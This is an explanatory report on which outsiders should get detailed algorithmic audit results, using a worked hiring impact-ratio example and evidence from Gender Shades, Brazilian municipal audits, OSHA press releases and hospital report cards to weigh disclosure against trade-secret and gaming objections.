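# Who Should Get Access to Detailed Algorithmic Audit Results: Journalists, Researchers and Inspectors General

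## What is an algorithmic audit, and what kinds of result does it leave behind?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system, or of its developer's practices, against stated criteria. The system may rank job applicants, select welfare claims for fraud checks or choose which videos a platform recommends. It may also be a large AI model that a frontier developer (a company working at or near the highest current level of capability) offers to the public. The criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. The auditor writes a report on the audited body (the company or public agency under examination), but the public often sees only a summary or nothing at all. The debate about access is over which outsiders should see the detailed findings, and on what terms.

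The word "audit" is used more loosely for algorithms than in software engineering, so knowing only that a system has been audited reveals very little. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) quotes the software industry standard, which defines an audit as an independent check that products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four British regulators use the word for any assessment of an algorithmic system, from a reading of the company's policies to an inspection of its code. They warn that an audit without agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. Standards are still limited. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor and that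 over half of the documents did not specify any auditor role.

The British regulators distinguish three kinds of audit by what the auditor examines. In a governance audit, the auditor checks policies, documentation and human oversight. In an empirical audit, the auditor measures the system's outputs, sometimes using inputs they created. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the system's code, data and methods. An empirical audit can establish that outcomes are lopsided, but it generally does not show why.

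The choice of criteria matters just as much. ProPublica, an American newsroom, compared the predictions of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, with what defendants did over the next two years. It argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different test of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has fixed the criteria. A reader who had only one side's conclusion could not have seen that the two sides defined fairness differently.

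### Who does the auditing

Some audits are internal. Google's engineers routinely review one another's code, and American banks evaluate their own models under a Federal Reserve supervisory letter.

In a commissioned audit, the audited body hires an outside firm, sometimes because the law requires it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with all their duties under the Act. New York City requires an audit of automated hiring tools.

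Writers often sort audits into first-, second- and third-party ones, but they disagree on what the labels mean, so the developer may have paid for a "third-party" audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a consultancy hired by the developer as a second-party auditor and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one by a contractual counterparty, such as a city checking software it is about to buy, and counts an ostensibly independent firm engaged for the job as a third party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by outside contractors as internal self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

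Regulators inspect algorithms under legal powers and don't need the company's invitation. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, rather than the cheapest rates. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, audit online services itself or order a report from a "skilled person".

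Outsiders also run audits without the audited body's help. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 bots to watch TikTok videos and find out what the recommendation system would learn about each bot and show it next. The British regulators cite a count of 62 audit studies that academics had published in English by 2022. Most researchers who do such work have neither the company's data nor its algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* notes that this work has been important in exposing faults but does not conventionally count as auditing. It fits the definition above as long as the method is structured and the criteria are explicit. The outsiders also own the results and decide what to publish, a difference that matters for access.

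### Access to the system and access to the results

People who call for "access" in this field may mean access to a system so that they can audit it, or access to an earlier auditor's findings.

Much of the technical literature concerns auditors' access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which internal teams can see everything inside the system, trusted outside auditors get a partial view, regulators get a partial or full view, and independent researchers can only send in inputs and observe the outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats model access, data and computing power as three resources, varies them together and measures how well the audit performs. An auditor who can inspect a model's internal workings should do better than one who cannot. AI firms are reluctant to allow that much access, though some permit embedded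 assessments, in which evaluators have employee-like access.

Access to an audit's results is separate from access to the system, because someone can read a finished audit without using the system at all. A regulator who receives a consultant's report has the findings without ever having run the model. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters had all their own test records but could not see TikTok's code. The risks also differ. An auditor with access to the inside of a model may see anything in it, whereas a report contains only what the auditor chose to write down, and someone can edit it before sharing it further. The distinction is less clear when the results are very detailed. A spreadsheet of the scores that a tool gave to thousands of applicants is an audit result, but a competitor could learn a good deal about the tool from it. Even a good answer to who should see detailed findings would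 not settle how much access to the system an auditor should have.

### The layers of result

An audit can leave behind up to five layers of material, each more detailed than the one before.

| Layer | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that an audit took place | A date, perhaps the auditor's name | Anyone |
| Public summary | The scope and main conclusions, sometimes a few figures | Anyone |
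| Redacted report | The full report minus the passages that somebody has cut | Selected outsiders, sometimes the public |
| Full report | The auditor's complete account of methods, evidence and findings | The auditor, the audited body's managers and board, sometimes a regulator |
| Working papers and data | Notes, test records, drafts, data extracts | The auditor for notes and tests, the audited body for the original records |

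"Detailed results" means the last two layers together: the full report and what a reader needs to check it.

No general rule determines who receives the results of an audit. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes reports that stay with internal management, reports that go to shareholders, business partners or regulators, and reports open to everyone. It also describes mixed arrangements, in which the public gets a summary and the organisation or a regulator gets the detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar split for the most capable AI models, with a summarised or redacted version for outsiders and the full report for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. The paper's reasons are that many details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

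A redacted report may contain as little as a public summary, but readers can see from the black bars that something is missing and roughly how much. A summary doesn't mark its omissions, so readers cannot tell whether its author left out a technical appendix or the main finding.

### An invented hiring example

A hypothetical employer uses an automated tool to select job applicants. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, with half of each group seeking office jobs and half seeking warehouse jobs. An outside auditor counts the applicants the tool selects.

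| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 430 of 1,000 (43%) | 0.86 |
| Office jobs | 300 of 500 (60%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.63 |
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.83 (men's rate over women's) |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Across all jobs that is 0.43 divided by 0.50, or 0.86.

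The usual benchmark for this ratio is 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". It comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination, adopted with other federal agencies. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) included the same ratio in New York City's hiring-audit rules.

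The benchmark's legal basis is now uncertain. In June, the US Justice Department concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The EEOC planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Title VII, the underlying statute, remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. The ratio also remains a common yardstick for auditors, whatever happens to the guidelines.

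Suppose the employer announces only that an independent auditor has examined its tool. Applicants learn nothing about how the tool treats them. If the employer also publishes a summary with the overall ratio, 0.86, applicants can see that the tool passes.

The full report breaks the figures down by job, and the ratio for office jobs is 0.63. The tool selected 190 women for office jobs and would have needed to select 240 to reach the benchmark. The overall figure hides this because the tool selected 110 fewer women than men for office work but 40 more for warehouse work, which leaves a gap of 70 in the totals. This can happen without anyone falsifying data. The guidelines apply to the selection process for each job, so under them the pooled figure is the wrong one to report. A redacted report might keep the breakdown and hide how the tool computes its scores, or it might black out the breakdown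 as commercially sensitive, which would leave the reader with only the overall 0.86 and a reason to be suspicious.

Readers need the counts as well as the ratio to test whether chance could explain even the pooled gap, so a summary that gives only "0.86" makes that test impossible. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the ratio measures the size of a gap but not how easily chance could have produced it. They compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 and 2 of 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but in the small firm one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. The invented employer's ratio of 0.86 is above the 0.8 threshold, but with 2,000 applicants, a standard test gives odds of about 1 in 600 that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the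 one between 50% and 43%. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. That is why Raghavan and Kim call a ratio below 0.8 neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding of disparate impact.

The full report shows the office gap but not its cause. Suppose the employer says that office work requires a bookkeeping certificate and that more men hold one. In one possible set of applicant records, 400 of the men and 200 of the women have the certificate, and the tool selects 71% of holders and 16% of everyone else, regardless of sex. That yields 300 men and 190 women, so the certificate accounts for the whole gap. (Whether the job really needs the certificate is a separate question, which US law leaves the employer to answer.) In another possible set, 250 men and 250 women hold it. The tool selects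 225 of those men and 150 of those women, plus 75 men and 40 women without it. The totals are again 300 and 190, but the tool now selects 90% of male certificate holders and 60% of female ones. The table in the full report would be the same in both cases, so an outsider would need the applicant records to tell them apart.

Missing records can distort the result just as much. Suppose another 100 women applied for office jobs, but the auditor left them out because the file showed no outcome for them. If the tool rejected them all, the true office ratio is 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio is 0.81 and the tool passes after all. A careful auditor would mention the exclusion in the full report, but readers would need the employer's original logs to find out what happened to those women.

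The scores behind the decisions matter for a similar reason. Many hiring tools score each applicant, and the employer chooses the cut-off. Raghavan and Kim note that an employer could pick a cut-off that evens out selection rates even though the ranking strongly favours one group. Someone with the scores can try other cut-offs and see how the selection rates change.

The main candidates to read such a file are inspectors general, researchers and journalists. An inspector general is an independent official inside government who audits and investigates an agency and reports on it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that these officials investigate AI-related failures and assess whether agencies' internal audits are adequate. Researchers would rerun the analysis and test explanations such as the certificate. Some would do this as vetted researchers, whom an authority has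 approved to receive non-public data for a stated project. Journalists would look for the women who applied for the office jobs and tell the public what the 0.86 figure doesn't show.

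## Why give outsiders the detail, and does it change what audited bodies do?

An inspector general, a researcher and a journalist would each have their own reasons for wanting the invented employer's file. Supporters of wider access often group all such reasons under "accountability". Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines the word more narrowly, which helps to distinguish these reasons. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court or an audit office.

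By this definition, a company that posts an audit report on its website has not yet accounted to anyone. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, because it can give a forum information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will look at it. Forums also differ in their standards and powers. Inspectors general and audit offices check legality and efficiency, but they usually depend on a minister or a parliament to enforce their recommendations. Professional peers judge by the standards of their trade. Interest groups and clients often cannot impose consequences. Bovens was writing about public authorities, whose officials generally have a duty to answer to somebody, but a private company that commissions an audit may have no such duty.

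### The arguments for wider access

An audited body that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the audit, and outsiders need the details to tell whether it did. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from hiring. Pymetrics, which sells a tool for screening candidates, funded an audit of that tool, helped set the audit's scope and co-authored the published paper. The auditors found no breach of the four-fifths rule, but they did not test combinations of race and sex, so they could have missed a problem that affected only Black women. HireVue, another screening company, hired an independent firm, which found no bias. But HireVue had excluded its most controversial features, facial analysis and predictions of employee performance, from the audit.

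Frontier developers have similar ties to some of their evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about their models. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that readers of a detailed report can examine the evidence, find the gaps and tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one.

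The right reader for this purpose is another expert, who has to notice that the auditor left 100 women out of the hiring figures and then work out how much including them could change the result. Most applicants could not do that, and a journalist would probably need help. Proposals for a public body to oversee auditors respond to the same worry.

Disclosure may also push an audited body to fix a fault that it would rather leave alone, but only if it reaches someone who can penalize inaction, such as a prosecutor or a large customer. Customers and voters need to know who is at fault, what the fault is and how serious it is, early enough to affect the next contract or election. They seldom need working papers. A prosecutor needs much more detail, because the evidence has to stand up in court.

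Other organisations can learn from an audit too. Bovens observes that when one official has to account in public, others in similar positions learn what people expect of them and what works. In the hiring example, any employer with several kinds of job could learn that a pooled impact ratio may hide a large gap in one of them. The employer needs to know the method and the fault to learn this, but not the company's name. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends sharing anonymous, aggregate insights across many evaluations, including recurring failures and evaluators' performance. Anonymity removes most of the pressure on the company at fault, though it may make companies more willing to take part.

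The remaining argument is that an audited body owes information to the people its system affects, even if disclosure changes nobody's behaviour. A woman whom the tool rejected for an office job has an interest in knowing that it selected men at a much higher rate. She also has an interest in seeing her own record, perhaps because she is one of the 100 whom the auditor left out, but she has no comparable claim to the other applicants' records. When the audited body is a public agency, the claim extends to citizens in general, who have delegated power to the agency and cannot choose a different one. Bovens adds that a public account can give victims a place to voice grievances and can help people accept a decision they dislike.

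A single release of documents is unlikely to satisfy all these readers. Removing the company's name would suit other employers but frustrate customers, and releasing the full applicant records would help a researcher but expose the applicants. Even where people can read a report, they may not act on it. Bovens notes that school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the written reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public.

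### The companies that Gender Shades named

The claim that disclosure changes behaviour can be tested, but the best-known test in AI is old and concerns products from 2017 and 2018. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that labelled faces as male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of parliamentarians, balanced by sex and skin tone, and reported error rates for each combination of the two. Microsoft's software was wrong about 6.2% of faces overall, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 percentage points higher than for the group it handled best.

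Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and released the version naming them in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the original audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
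| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The gap is the error rate for the worst-served group minus the error rate for the best-served group, in percentage points. All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

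The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested their software in 2017, so it may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon after news that police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the original audit. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by that audit. The timing is also ambiguous. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the public learned the companies' names, so its engineers had probably started before publication. A private warning with a publication date attached may have been enough to prompt the change.

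IBM also tested its new version on a replica of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up measured 16.97%. The figures differed largely because IBM counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the follow-up counted every answer. Without details of both methods, readers could only have guessed which figure to trust.

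The improvement was real but narrow. Geiger and colleagues describe a later audit by Raji, Gebru and others that found no significant differences by sex or skin colour in the systems from the original audit. A 2019 US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms examined a different task, matching one photograph to another, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also report that some critics objected to police surveillance itself and did not want it to become more accurate, so a company that fixed its error rates had not addressed their objection.

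### Brazilian mayors and local radio

Brazil provides a much stronger test because the federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Starting in 2003, it sent 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality drawn, where they spent about ten days tracing how federal money had been used. Prosecutors, the federal audit court and the municipal legislature received the detailed report, while the public received a summary through the internet and the media.

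In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. Chance determined whether a municipality was audited before or after the vote. The researchers counted fraudulent purchasing, diversion of funds and inflated invoices as violations, and compared municipalities with the same number of them.

On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to the mayor's chances of re-election, but the content of the report did. With two violations, the likelihood of re-election fell by seven percentage points, or 17%, and with three it fell by almost fourteen points. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and to have punished only the mayors who exceeded that level.

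Local radio made the effect larger in both directions. In a municipality with one station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by eleven percentage points. Where there was local radio and auditors found no corruption, the mayor's chance rose by seventeen points. The lottery did not determine which towns had a radio station, so some other difference between towns could in principle explain the pattern. Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population, urbanisation and political competition, and their estimates barely changed. They had no direct evidence of how voters heard about the audits, but newspapers described candidates using them. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger put the findings on pamphlets and a large screen in the centre of town, and won by 200 votes.

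Voting out a corrupt mayor doesn't necessarily bring in an honest one, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) looked at later corruption in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice, which let them compare municipalities on their first audit with those audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%.

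The audits were carried out and published together, so the 8% includes the effect of the auditors' visit. The neighbouring municipalities give a better idea of what information does on its own. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. The most likely explanation is that mayors heard what had happened in neighbouring municipalities and revised their estimate of the risk.

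Avis and colleagues also built a model to separate the possible causes, and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal costs. In their simulations, a 10% rise in those costs cut corruption by about 9.8%, while telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits had a modest effect. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the prosecutors, who had the detailed reports, mattered more than the voters, who had the summaries.

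The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, meaning irregularities that did not involve corruption. This makes the Brazilian result harder to apply to algorithms, because a hiring tool that selects too few women is usually closer to mismanagement than to corruption.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Evidence about private firms comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which each year can inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces it regulates. Under a rule it adopted in 2009, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when the penalties from an inspection passed a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The release named the facility and described specific violations, such as missing guardrails and improvised wiring.

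Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as an experiment. A firm with a $41,000 penalty probably resembles one with a $39,000 penalty in most ways, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson then looked at other facilities in the same industry nearby. If publicity works as a warning, they should improve even though OSHA had penalised a different facility.

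Peers within five kilometres of a publicised facility had 73% fewer violations and also fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The conversion into inspections is less certain than the fall in violations. An earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reported the same 73% but conservatively equated it to at least 40 inspections.

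Publicity led to substantial improvements at facilities in areas with strong unions but none in areas with weak ones, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. This is probably because organised workers could use the news to demand safer conditions. In later slides, Johnson (2022) reports larger effects where local newspapers were strong. Customers can also apply pressure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after a press release about its safety violations.

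OSHA alarmed a firm's neighbours by publishing only the firm's name, a list of violations and the penalty, without releasing its inspectors' files. For deterrence, then, a short, specific notice may work as well as a long report. But OSHA's notice was credible because a government inspector with legal powers had already established the facts. An auditor paid by the company would have more to prove, so the evidence would matter more.

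### Hospitals that avoided sicker patients

Publication can also make things worse. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate among coronary bypass patients, and it later published figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania released similar report cards in November 1992. The states used patient records to adjust the figures for how ill the patients were. But doctors could see risks that weren't in the records, so they could improve their scores by declining to operate on patients who looked likely to die.

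Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether this happened in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), comparing trends among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards came in, surgery shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run. This conclusion holds only if trends in the two states would otherwise have matched those elsewhere. It is consistent with a survey from the time in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

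Earlier studies of New York's report cards found dramatic improvements, but they mostly looked at patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest people, the death rate after surgery falls even when more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues therefore included everyone whom hospitals admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. They could do this because they had insurance claims for individual patients, and the published figures would never have shown the problem.

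An employer could manage a hiring figure in much the same way. Suppose the invented employer wants to raise its public score of 0.86 and selects another 40 women for warehouse jobs, changing nothing else. The published pooled impact ratio rises to 0.94, but both kinds of job now fail the four-fifths test. The ratio for office jobs is still 0.63, and the warehouse ratio has dropped from 0.83 to 0.71, with men now the disadvantaged group. The hospital evidence is therefore a strong objection to publishing a single score, but it also supports giving researchers the records behind the score, since somebody has to check how the audited body achieved it.

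### How AI companies respond to outside findings

The closest thing to a systematic test for frontier AI is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They extracted 1,120 findings and classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

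They then looked for responses. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a model change or an access restriction, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but this involved binding action in only one case.

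The 86% figure measures public acknowledgement, and companies may fix things quietly. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the Gender Shades audit when they announced their new versions. Megvii appeared the least responsive of the three, at least in English-language sources, yet its error gap fell from 33.7 points to 3.6. A researcher who counted only credited responses would have recorded Megvii as a failure, but Raji and Buolamwini found the improvement by testing the product again.

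The Belfer Center study also has no comparison group: all of its findings came from published reports, so it cannot show whether companies would have done less about the same findings in private. Still, an outsider who reads about a serious fault in a frontier model usually has no public evidence that the developer dealt with it. Casper and colleagues propose formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight of food, drugs and transport. In Bovens's terms, the evaluators have supplied the information, but no forum can require the developer to answer.

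### Publicity without consequences

Sceptics such as Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see into a system and still lack the power to change it. Geiger and colleagues cite them for the view that transparency can help accountability but doesn't guarantee it. Evidence from other fields mostly supports this. Publicity about unsafe workplaces had no effect where unions were weak, and most of the fall in Brazilian corruption seems to have come from fear of the courts.

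Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu add that an inadequate audit can do harm by giving false assurance that a company is complying with laws or norms. They call this "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although Google had lost several court rulings over its services during the same period. Goodman and Trehu explain that such an assessment tests a firm against its own goals, which is less demanding than using someone else's standard. A reader with the full document could at least see which test the assessor had applied.

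The problem in their longest example is harder to fix with more detail. After pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their scathing 89-page final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called the company's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal", and the press covered the report widely. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody could compel it to go further. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures revived many of the same criticisms.

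The audit was not specifically about algorithms, and Murphy has maintained that it produced important results that the later crisis overshadowed. But even though the public had a long, critical report by auditors who had shown their independence, Goodman and Trehu conclude that reputational damage was not enough to force the reforms. Publishing detail can expose a superficial audit, but it is much less useful against a company that accepts the embarrassment and continues as before.

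### How far the evidence carries over to AI

These studies test whether naming someone and giving a reasonably specific account of the fault changes behaviour. None compares a summary with a full report, so none directly tests the effect of detail. The evidence from Brazil comes closest, because prosecutors received more information than the public did and seem to have had more influence. But prosecutors can also bring charges, so their influence may have had little to do with the length of the report.

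The findings on mayors and factories are also hard to apply to algorithms because many algorithmic audits are voluntary. A Brazilian mayor could not refuse an audit, and an employer could not easily keep OSHA out. A company that expects an auditor to publish everything can decline the audit, or narrow its scope as HireVue did, and the studies of compulsory inspection don't measure how often that would happen. The Brazilian and OSHA results are a better guide where the law requires an audit.

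Readers also need to know whom to pressure. Voters knew who their mayor was and workers knew where they worked, but a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used an automated tool, let alone which company made it. The warning effect that Johnson found also depends on how many organisations there are to warn. Thousands of employers use hiring tools, and bad press about one might deter its neighbours, much as it deterred workplaces near an offending factory. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they already follow one another closely, so they may learn little from a published finding about one of them.

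A regulator that receives many audits of hiring tools could answer part of the question by copying the Brazilian lottery. It would publish a random half of the audits in full and the rest as summaries, then compare the tools a year later. To avoid repeating the hospitals' experience, it would have to measure the tools using applicant records, including those of people who never reached a tool's final ranking.

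## Which reasons for withholding detail hold up?

If a regulator planned to publish half of its hiring audits in full, companies would object, and some of their objections would be sound. Companies usually cite trade secrets, gaming by the people a tool judges, security, privacy, the candour of future audits and, in the United States, constitutional limits on compelled speech. Each objection applies only to particular material and particular readers. If a competitor could copy a scoring formula from an audit, the regulator would have a reason to keep the formula off the internet, but not to hide the invented employer's 0.63 ratio for office jobs from an inspector general.

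### Trade secrets

One reason given for withholding detail is the risk of free-riding. If a rival can copy a tool from its audit for almost nothing, developers may invest less in new ones. Most of what a rival could use is in the audit's working papers, which contain the source code, the weight the tool gives each factor, and individual applicants' scores, from which a rival might work out the weights. A full report may describe the method closely enough to help a rival, but a public summary hardly ever would.

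Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this can happen in commercial markets but find the argument weak elsewhere. When a government agency builds its own tool, the public has already paid for development, so there is no investment to recoup. Much the same is true when an agency commissions a custom tool, because the contract price covers the research. The argument therefore applies mainly to tools that companies sell to private customers and to off-the-shelf products that agencies buy.

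Even for those, the usual limits on trade secrecy work badly. A manufacturer's secret normally lasts until a rival takes the product apart or invents the same thing independently. A hiring tool produces thousands of decisions about separate people, so a rival has nothing to take apart, and often only the employer has the data needed to build a similar tool. The secret can therefore last far longer than the developer needs to earn back its costs.

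Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a trade secret exists. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which nobody can test a claim of trade secrecy without seeing the information, but showing it could destroy the secret. Most companies therefore simply claim secrecy, even over material that may not qualify.

American law makes such a claim fairly easy to sustain once a federal agency holds the document. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store had taken in food stamps from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Following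 a 1974 decision, several appeals courts had long held that a company's information was confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The district court found that releasing the figures might do grocers some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them.

The Supreme Court reversed that order and discarded the harm test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the vote was six to three, with Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissenting in part. They would have required proof of some harm.

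An agency that promises to keep companies' audits confidential can therefore refuse a journalist's request without showing that publication would hurt anyone. But the ruling only interprets one statutory exemption, so Congress could still require publication. The case also concerned requests from the public, not what an inspector inside government may read.

The exemption also covers only "commercial" information. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), a newsroom had asked for several years of reports on the staff of federal contractors, which contain totals by characteristics such as race and ethnicity. The Ninth Circuit held in July 2025 that data on the make-up of a workforce is not commercial and that the department must release it, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025) explains.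 A table of selection rates by sex looks more like those staff totals than like a grocer's sales. The error rates of a product on the market are a harder case, since customers might use them to choose between products.

European law goes further, because a company cannot decide for itself whether its reason for withholding detail is valid. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her about the assessment suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had not properly explained the assessment, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the case reached the EU's highest court.

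The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that the person concerned can understand, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company thinks the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

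This answers Katyal's paradox well, since an official can see the alleged secret without it becoming public. But the right belongs to the person the system judged, so a journalist or researcher cannot use it to obtain an audit of how the system treats everyone else.

### Gaming by the people being judged

An applicant who knows how a tool works may be able to improve her score without becoming better at the job. Cofone and Strandburg set four conditions for disclosure to cause serious gaming. The tool must rely on a loose stand-in, or proxy, for the quality that matters. People must be able to change that proxy, the change must be easy, and it must raise their score without making them more deserving.

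They give the example of a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. If it selects people who have volunteered for ten hours a week over five years, it can safely announce the rule, because few people without that devotion would go to so much trouble. If it selects anyone who has volunteered once for ten hours, applicants can easily game the rule, but the rule was a poor measure of devotion anyway. Some good rules do stop working once they are known. Police who know where a gang meets have an excellent way to identify its members until the gang finds out and moves.

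Some responses to disclosure are welcome. Suppose the invented employer reveals that its tool favours people with a bookkeeping certificate. Some applicants will study for one, which makes them better qualified, but others will forge one. A woman might also remove signs of her sex from her CV because the tool wrongly marks women down. Cofone and Strandburg count this change as correcting an error.

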